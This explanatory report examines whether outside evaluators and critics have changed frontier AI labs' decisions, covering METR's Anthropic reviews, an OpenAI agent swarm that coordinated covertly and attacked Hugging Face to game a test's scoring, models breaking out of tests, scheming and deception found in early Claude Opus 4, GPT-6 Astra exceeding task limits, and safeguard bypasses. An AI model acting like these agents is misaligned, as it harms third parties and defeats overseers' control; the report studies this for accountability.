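METR was right to judge Anthropic's conclusion separately from its argument, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But METR's reasons for agreeing with the conclusion would not apply to a new model, which would not have been in public use for months. Anthropic had already announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and METR's review expressly did not cover it. The review took nine weeks, and by the time it appeared, the model it covered was no longer Anthropic's most capable.

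METR published two versions of its review, one assessing the risk report as it stood and one assuming Anthropic would correct the survey result. It told readers to use the first, which preserved a public record of the mistake. Anthropic could have vetoed both versions but did not, and it redacted nothing.

### What four companies could keep out

Later in May METR published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that went into the public one. A company could also withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers could not know whether a fifth company had seen its private report and left.

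METR also candidly acknowledged that it had left out some unflattering claims because it needed good relations with the companies. Unlike disclosed redactions, these omissions are invisible to readers, and they all favour the companies. METR's criticism of a lab is therefore stronger evidence than a lack of criticism.

### Two lighter checks

Anthropic kept a good deal of control over METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September (METR, 2026). METR had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

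On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August 2026 report. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. As before, Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's document can find flaws in its argument, but they can't learn that an experiment failed on 4% of cases unless the company wrote that down.

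### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access for its next project. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included roughly 15 staff interviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, headcount and forecasts for a future model. It did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

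METR published the results on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

The part of the evidence that readers can see is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so if it had been rising by 10 points a year, it was now rising by 19. On that scale, METR's 95% confidence interval is 15 to 28 points, but it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give anything from 11 to 29 points, and that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally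 well. A rise of 11 points would mean almost no acceleration.

METR got a lower figure, 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Access to unreleased models helped rule out one explanation for the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could attribute the change to a single jump with Mythos, after which progress continued at the old rate. That explanation did not fit once the internal models were included.

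METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it was far less sure about the 80%. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these polls little weight, since a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

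Chan and Huamani reported that METR found no obstacle, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material was confidential and might help its competitors move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered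 key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power), and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

As a result, readers cannot check the main estimate. The published benchmark analysis is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

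Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could hurt Anthropic commercially and help its rivals speed up. That is a credible reason to withhold a training method, but it is less clear why it would justify withholding every measure of how fast the company is moving. Anthropic alone decided what to redact.

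Anthropic had invited more scrutiny on this point a year earlier, when it asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its pilot report. METR compared the full and public texts and judged the redactions reasonable. In November, METR reported Anthropic's reason but did not endorse it.

Anthropic also cancelled one part of the project midway, a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, and it disclosed the cancellation. The result would have let outsiders compare Anthropic's use of computing power with its statements about safety.

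### One estimate in two versions

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

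The public sentence is compatible with a best estimate just under two, but someone who read only that sentence would think Anthropic had ruled out a possibility it privately considered plausible. According to Chan and Huamani, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. People often drop the uncertainty when they shorten a long passage, but here the omission made the company's situation look calmer.

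The wording matters because Anthropic's safety framework has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further. After reading the assessment and the framework, she wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

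### What Anthropic changed

The table applies the four links to METR's five reviews and its November assessment.

| METR's work | Access | Finding | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: pilot sabotage report | Full draft, written answers, one private interview | Risk low, some reasoning overconfident | Complete | Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure |
| March 2026: Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Full report, answers to over two dozen questions | Risk very low, several claims weakly supported | Two versions | METR expected Anthropic to revise the report |
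| May 2026: automated R&D, February report | Unpublished supplement and survey questions | Evidence inadequate, conclusion right on other grounds | Complete, despite Anthropic's veto right | METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result |
| October 2026: misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report only | Lightweight assessment of the written argument | Complete, despite Anthropic's veto right | No announced change |
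| November 2026: automated R&D, August report | Private version of the report and internal data | Risk low in July, warning threshold plausibly crossed | Important redactions described | No announced change |
| November 2026: speed of progress | Eleven weeks, internal data, about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI | Conclusions published, most of the key evidence removed | No announced change |

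Most of the changes are corrections to documents. They are useful because other people rely on those documents, but a lab gives up little by making them. There is no public sign that Anthropic delayed, restricted or withdrew a model because of any of these reviews. The reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came too late to delay a launch, and METR did not think either model was too dangerous to sell.

Preparing transcripts for METR led to the biggest correction. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

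The fourth break-in happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR could not have known about it in March, when it was reassured by the absence of major incidents with that model. The incident might not have changed METR's verdict, because it had the same cause as the other three, a test wrongly connected to the internet, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. But it shows why METR had advised Anthropic in October 2025 to put more effort into collecting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

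Four of the five errors that came to light made things look safer than they were: Anthropic's first answer on training pressure, the missing survey answer, the "factor of 2" sentence and the incomplete search. The fifth, the flawed side-task experiment, made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous. Five cases prove little, because if errors were equally likely to go either way, at least four out of five would make things look safer about 19% of the time (6 chances in 32). METR was also looking for overconfidence, and would be more likely to find it. Still, one would expect this pattern from sincere people whose employer benefits from good news.

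Changes in Anthropic's policy are harder to trace to METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research and changes to the rules on redactions and on the review of risk reports. In May, METR had criticised how the company treated automated research, which may have contributed. But Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration in February, and it had its own reasons to revise a threshold that its models were approaching.

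In May METR said it hoped to replace Anthropic's general veto over its work with a right only to make redactions, and by the November review Anthropic had only that right. Anthropic had removed nothing in May or October, when it still had the veto, but it removed most of the key evidence in November, probably because METR had seen far more sensitive material by then. METR's opinion was better informed as a result of this access, but the public saw only a small part of the evidence behind it.

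### A reviewer who comes by invitation

Anthropic invited METR to do this work although no law required it to, which counts in the company's favour. METR published an unflattering comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements while the company was preparing for an IPO, and Anthropic did not stop it. A lab that only wanted good publicity could have chosen a more timid reviewer or shared less data.

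But METR reviews Anthropic by invitation, and so on Anthropic's terms. In most of its reviews, METR assesses whether an argument that Anthropic wrote is sound, so Anthropic has already chosen the question. When Anthropic cancelled the check on computing power, METR could only report the cancellation. The auditors in Gujarat's reformed system had a regulator's backing, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's continued willingness to give it access. METR noted in November that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence of independence, although its admission in May shows that it does not always resist the pressure.

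Reviewing labs by invitation also distorts comparisons between them. METR's list of updates contains no similar series of risk report reviews for any other company. Suppose two labs each have ten faults. The first invites an evaluator, who finds and publishes seven, while the second invites nobody and one of its faults leaks. A customer who counted the known faults would choose the second lab. The public knows about Anthropic's miscounted survey because Anthropic let an outsider look at it, and other labs may have made worse mistakes that no outsider has had the chance to find.

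METR has not yet had to say publicly that a finished Anthropic model is too dangerous to release, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would hold the model back, or whether it would invite METR to do another review.

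## How often has outside criticism changed what labs do?

METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct documents but, as far as outsiders can tell, not to hold back a model. Other critics may have achieved more, but their influence is hard to prove because labs rarely say why they changed course and have reasons to present a change as their own idea. Criticism that a lab ignores leaves little trace, so the known cases probably make critics look more effective than they are.

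When a lab fixes a fault after critics publicise it, the timing alone is weak evidence that the criticism caused the fix. Suppose critics publicise 100 faults in AI models and the labs fix 90 of them. If the labs would have fixed 60 of those anyway, the critics caused only 30 of the repairs. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones.

The evidence that criticism changed what a lab did is stronger if the lab credits the critics or quickly drops a policy it had been defending. It is stronger still if similar companies that nobody criticised did not change.

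### Companies that researchers had named

One study includes that kind of comparison, though it predates today's chatbots. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese product, could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The software made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women. The researchers named the companies when they published their results in February 2018.

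Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
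| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is good evidence that naming the companies made a difference, but it is weaker than evidence from an experiment. There were only five companies, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may have been improving as well. The named companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for. When the second study named Amazon, the company disputed the study's methods. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and did not credit the research.

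The conditions were also unusually favourable to the critics. The products were already on sale, so critics could test them without permission, and anyone could understand the result. Fixing the fault gave the companies a better product to sell, whereas a frontier lab that delays a launch gives up revenue.

### Three reversals at OpenAI

Outside criticism had its clearest effect when the press reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, which put departing employees' shares at risk unless they promised not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper broke the story in Vox on 17 May 2024. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature on them, and on 23 May OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise. Altman said that staff had already spent about a month revising the paperwork, so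 new leavers might have got better terms anyway. But without the story, OpenAI probably had little reason to release people who had already signed, or to do it that week.

There is equally strong evidence that outside criticism changed OpenAI's plans for its nonprofit. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees, charities and AI researchers campaigned against the plan, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. It is harder to tell how much the campaigners contributed, because they could only persuade, while the attorneys general could have gone to court and Musk was already suing over the plan. The campaigners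 also won less than they wanted, since almost the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's.

The third reversal came in April 2025, when users' complaints forced OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI then promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, such as deception, as possible reasons to block a launch. But the users were also customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withdraw the update.

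### Faults that testers found

Government testers have had more frequent but smaller successes. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described faults that the British institute and the American centre had found. The American centre found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, that could have let an attacker take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already on sale. While OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the British institute sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. The institute also found a general method of getting past Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of just blocking that method.

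The labs credited the testers, so the evidence that outsiders caused these repairs is strong. But labs prefer to publicise faults they have fixed, and none of these repairs is known to have delayed a launch.

The closest an outside tester has come to vetoing a model was in May 2025. Apollo Research had found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to use it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, said that later training had largely fixed the problem, and released the finished version. Apollo's warning may have made Anthropic more careful, but Anthropic's own testers had noticed related faults, and Apollo had rejected an unfinished version.

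When the British institute tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, it found a weakness in the safeguards against hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that outside testers it had organised confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The finding probably improved the model, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

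The institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra had less visible effect. In the tests, the model sometimes acted outside its task, including by carrying out simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the instructions explicitly stated the limits. In *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Futurum Group reports this among several results it found hard to reconcile with the model's release.

### Late documents and low grades

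Critics have had mixed results in getting labs to publish safety documents on time. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. That November, it published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it launched the model. The letter may have helped, but new European rules on general-purpose models had taken effect in August, which gave Google another reason to publish on time.

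Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. They worked for its competitors, but the complaint was accurate, and xAI published a model card about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, but a month after the model's release it opened a web page with some of its safety test results. Criticism may have prompted both disclosures, but that is only a guess. Critics had attacked Google in April for the same thing xAI did in July, which suggests that protests had not changed the industry's habits.

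Some groups publish scorecards to make this pressure regular. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI and so has a cause of its own. A panel of experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. When Reuters asked xAI about the grades, the response was "Legacy media lies," in what seemed to be an automated reply.

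Grades have risen since the scorecard's first edition in December 2024, when OpenAI got a D+ and Meta an F. Meta published a safety framework two months later, but the F may not have prompted it, because Meta had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one by February 2025. The July 2025 edition praised OpenAI as the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that it had done so after the press reports about its exit agreements. No lab has said that it changed a safety practice to get a better grade, and SaferAI's three cuts to Anthropic's score had no obvious effect. The evidence that scorecards change what labs do is therefore weak, although they give journalists and investors a quick way to compare companies.

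### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and was running tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be cut off from one another and from the internet. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specific weakness. This was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs in the test.

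*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened next. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files there. On 11 July some of them began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part.

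The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, although early accounts said they wanted the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each answer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

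Hugging Face's security staff noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI said it had noticed too. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face said the agents had got into five customer datasets.

OpenAI invited the investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, to its premises, where they ended up spending six days. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. It excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, as well as the company's investigation and planned repairs. It could also redact any non-public information, and it allowed the report no more than 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

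The investigators got OpenAI to widen their access. They began with about 285 records of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back and gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Most of the records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

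They also wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR has since called for fuller investigations to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work. METR estimates that such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

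Officials could demand more than METR could. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November.

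California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has ruled on this, and OpenAI may count incidents differently. If the figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents OpenAI admitted to investigators. OpenAI told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab had found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

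California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The lawsuit could therefore affect OpenAI mainly through the court orders and the surrender of profits.

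OpenAI has promised stricter isolation for its tests, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. These changes are larger than any that METR's reviews led to at Anthropic. But the attack itself most likely prompted them, because OpenAI would have had to repair a broken test environment even if no outsider had investigated. METR's findings informed OpenAI's report, but there is no public evidence that they changed the repairs.

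### Has an outsider ever stopped a release?

No independent evaluator's finding is publicly known to have delayed or stopped the launch of a finished frontier model. One may have done so in private, since some discussions, such as those of OpenAI's safety committee, are confidential. Labs held back or withdrew several models in 2026, but nearly always for reasons they said they had found themselves.

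| When | Model | Who raised the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected organisations only |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon, then the US government | Offline for nearly three weeks |
| August | OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Some work paused, GPT-6 Astra released later |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's researchers | Release cancelled |
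| November | Anthropic's newest model | Anthropic | Release delayed by six weeks |

The June case is the exception, although the model was already on sale. Two days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got the model to give restricted information about cyberattacks. On 12 June the government banned Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

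The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Amodei argued that the method was narrow, and a person familiar with the company said it had been given 90 minutes to act. Weaker Claude models could reproduce the one exploit in the demonstration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Technology leaders complained in a letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, that the ban had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems.

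The government lifted the ban on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block such requests, though according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic set up a scheme for researchers to report similar faults and promised the government earlier access to future models.

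The evidence that an outsider caused this change is very strong, but Amazon was an unusual critic. It has invested heavily in Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models, and also makes competing ones. Rather than publish its finding, Amazon took it to officials who could act on it. The episode is much better evidence that an outside finding can stop a model than that this finding should have stopped this one.

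Officials have also slowed access to models without any published finding. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 by June, so the objection delayed the expansion by a month or two at most. The government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports.

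OpenAI's decision in September to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, shows how hard it is to tell what caused a lab to change course. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had done and more prone to push ahead without permission. The British institute had reported a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, so outside testers may have made OpenAI more alert to it, but OpenAI credited its own researchers. The decision also came within three weeks of Hawley's inquiry, California's investigation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, any of which could have made a cautious decision easier. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction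 to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but said outsiders needed a way to find out how such decisions are made.

It is also hard to tell whether outside critics influenced Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, Amodei said the company needed six more weeks, and possibly longer, to strengthen its latest model's safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture already had staff inside the company. Amodei said Anthropic had found that its filters against misuse were not good enough, and he did not credit any of the three.

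### Do evaluations give labs cover?

Critics who say that evaluations ended up serving the AI companies could cite this record. They argue that an evaluation protects the public only if someone has to act on a bad result, and usually nobody does. Meanwhile, the lab can tell customers and politicians that independent experts have tested its model. Outsiders then have to prove that a model is dangerous, when in the critics' view the lab should have to prove that it is safe. Evaluations also take up money and skilled people that could have gone into campaigning for a law.

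The weaker an evaluation is, the more false comfort it gives when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Larkspur's new model has a serious fault, and an evaluator has a 50% chance of finding such a fault if it exists. If the evaluator finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 11% (0.10 ÷ 0.90). If the evaluator has only three days, and so only a 10% chance of finding the fault, it falls to about 18% (0.18 ÷ 0.98). In both cases Larkspur can announce that outside experts found no serious problem, and few of its customers will know which kind of test it was.

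Beth Barnes of the evaluator METR told the 80,000 Hours podcast that its work so far had not provided "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements had limited what it could tell anyone. A LessWrong commenter on the *Brief independent investigation* made a similar complaint about the Hugging Face inquiry, accusing OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for having an independent inquiry. Having evaluators work inside a lab could make the problem worse. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, who calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

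The evaluators' main reply is that they have a different goal, which METR describes as informing the public about what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. By that measure, a launch that goes ahead isn't necessarily a failure. The information can also reach people who have more power than METR. California's complaint gives the same figure of about 700 attacking agents that METR had published in August, although the state could have got it from OpenAI. METR's reports also describe their limits at length, which helps anyone who reads more than the lab's announcement.

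American drug law supports the defenders' other argument, that a law is easier to pass when competent evaluators already exist. In 1938 the United States began requiring drug companies to show that their products were safe, and in 1962 it began requiring them to show that the products worked. A medical disaster prompted each law, but Congress could give the new duties to an existing agency. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI while evaluators were already testing models. This counts against the claim that voluntary testing prevents legislation, though it doesn't show that the testing helped the laws pass.

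The objection applies much more to the tests of GPT-5.5 than to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which METR criticised the company's public account of its progress two weeks before its shares began trading.

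## What would make labs act on outside findings?

Labs have fixed many faults that outsiders found, usually when the fix was cheap. To change a decision worth a lot of money, a bad finding has to cost the lab more than waiting would. In the game between Larkspur and Kestrel, a penalty slightly larger than the gain from shipping early was enough, because the lab was certain to pay it. A penalty that the lab will probably escape has to be far larger.

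This example uses invented numbers. A lab called Larkspur has a model with a serious fault and would make an extra $100 million by shipping it early. An evaluator gets the access it needs with probability 0.8. Given that access, it finds the fault with probability 0.5. If it does, the finding reaches the public in a usable form with probability 0.7, and a regulator or court then penalises Larkspur with probability 0.3. The probability that all four steps happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.084, or about one in twelve.

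A penalty therefore costs Larkspur, on average, 8.4% of its full amount. To outweigh the $100 million gain, the penalty has to exceed about $1.2 billion. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which would cost Larkspur $84,000 on average. Even if Larkspur were certain to pay, it would lose only 1% of what it gained. Lost customers and a lower share price could add to the penalty, but they would have to add more than a billion dollars.

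A smaller penalty could work instead of a huge one if it were more likely. The table gives the penalty that would deter Larkspur if one link became stronger and the other three stayed the same.

| Link | Probability now | Penalty needed if it rises by 0.1 | Penalty needed if it becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.8 | $1,058 million | $952 million |
| Finding | 0.5 | $992 million | $595 million |
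| Publication | 0.7 | $1,042 million | $833 million |
| Consequence | 0.3 | $893 million | $357 million |

The same increase in probability helps most at the weakest link. Adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.3 raises it by a third, while adding 0.1 to 0.8 raises it by an eighth. But some links may be harder to strengthen than others. Improving publication might take only a new contract clause, while improving the findings takes years of research.

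The links also affect one another. If bad findings become more likely to harm a lab, a lab that controls access has a reason to restrict it. Suppose the probability of a consequence doubles to 0.6, and Larkspur responds by cutting the evaluator's chance of access in half, to 0.4. The product is still 0.084. Tougher consequences therefore need to come with access that the lab cannot refuse.

### Who picks the outsider under the current rules

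Three American states, the European Union and the White House have rules or agreements that bear on outside scrutiny of frontier labs.

| | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Who chooses and pays | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional, but labs must disclose how far they used one | The lab | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
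| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional | The lab | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | The lab | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The lab | Under the law, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or an order to withdraw the model |
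| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor or evaluator assesses safety controls | The lab | A committee of the lab's board sees to the repair |

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Outside critics can use these documents to accuse a lab of breaking its own rules, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but neither law gives them any access. Advocates wanted compulsory audits in both states, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that both dropped the requirement. New York's governor also negotiated down the maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million that the legislature had passed.

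### The Illinois audit

In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification.

The audit duty covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Each must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting frontier safety experts and must describe its conflicts of interest in the report.

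These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts, but the lab still hires its own auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. The Act sets no limit on how long a lab may keep the same auditor. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so someone may have to decide whether a joint business group like the one Accenture has with Anthropic counts.

The auditor checks whether the lab has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, not whether its models are safe. The lab writes its own framework, and if Larkspur's calls only for tests that make a harmful request all at once, the auditor can confirm that Larkspur ran those tests and give it a clean report, even though the model will still help someone attack a hospital in twenty small steps.

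Even so, a compliance audit could settle disputes like the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI. An auditor would have had to find out how OpenAI's staff interpreted the disputed rule before the launch, and then sign a report on whether the company had followed it. The auditor must also assess the lab's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power.

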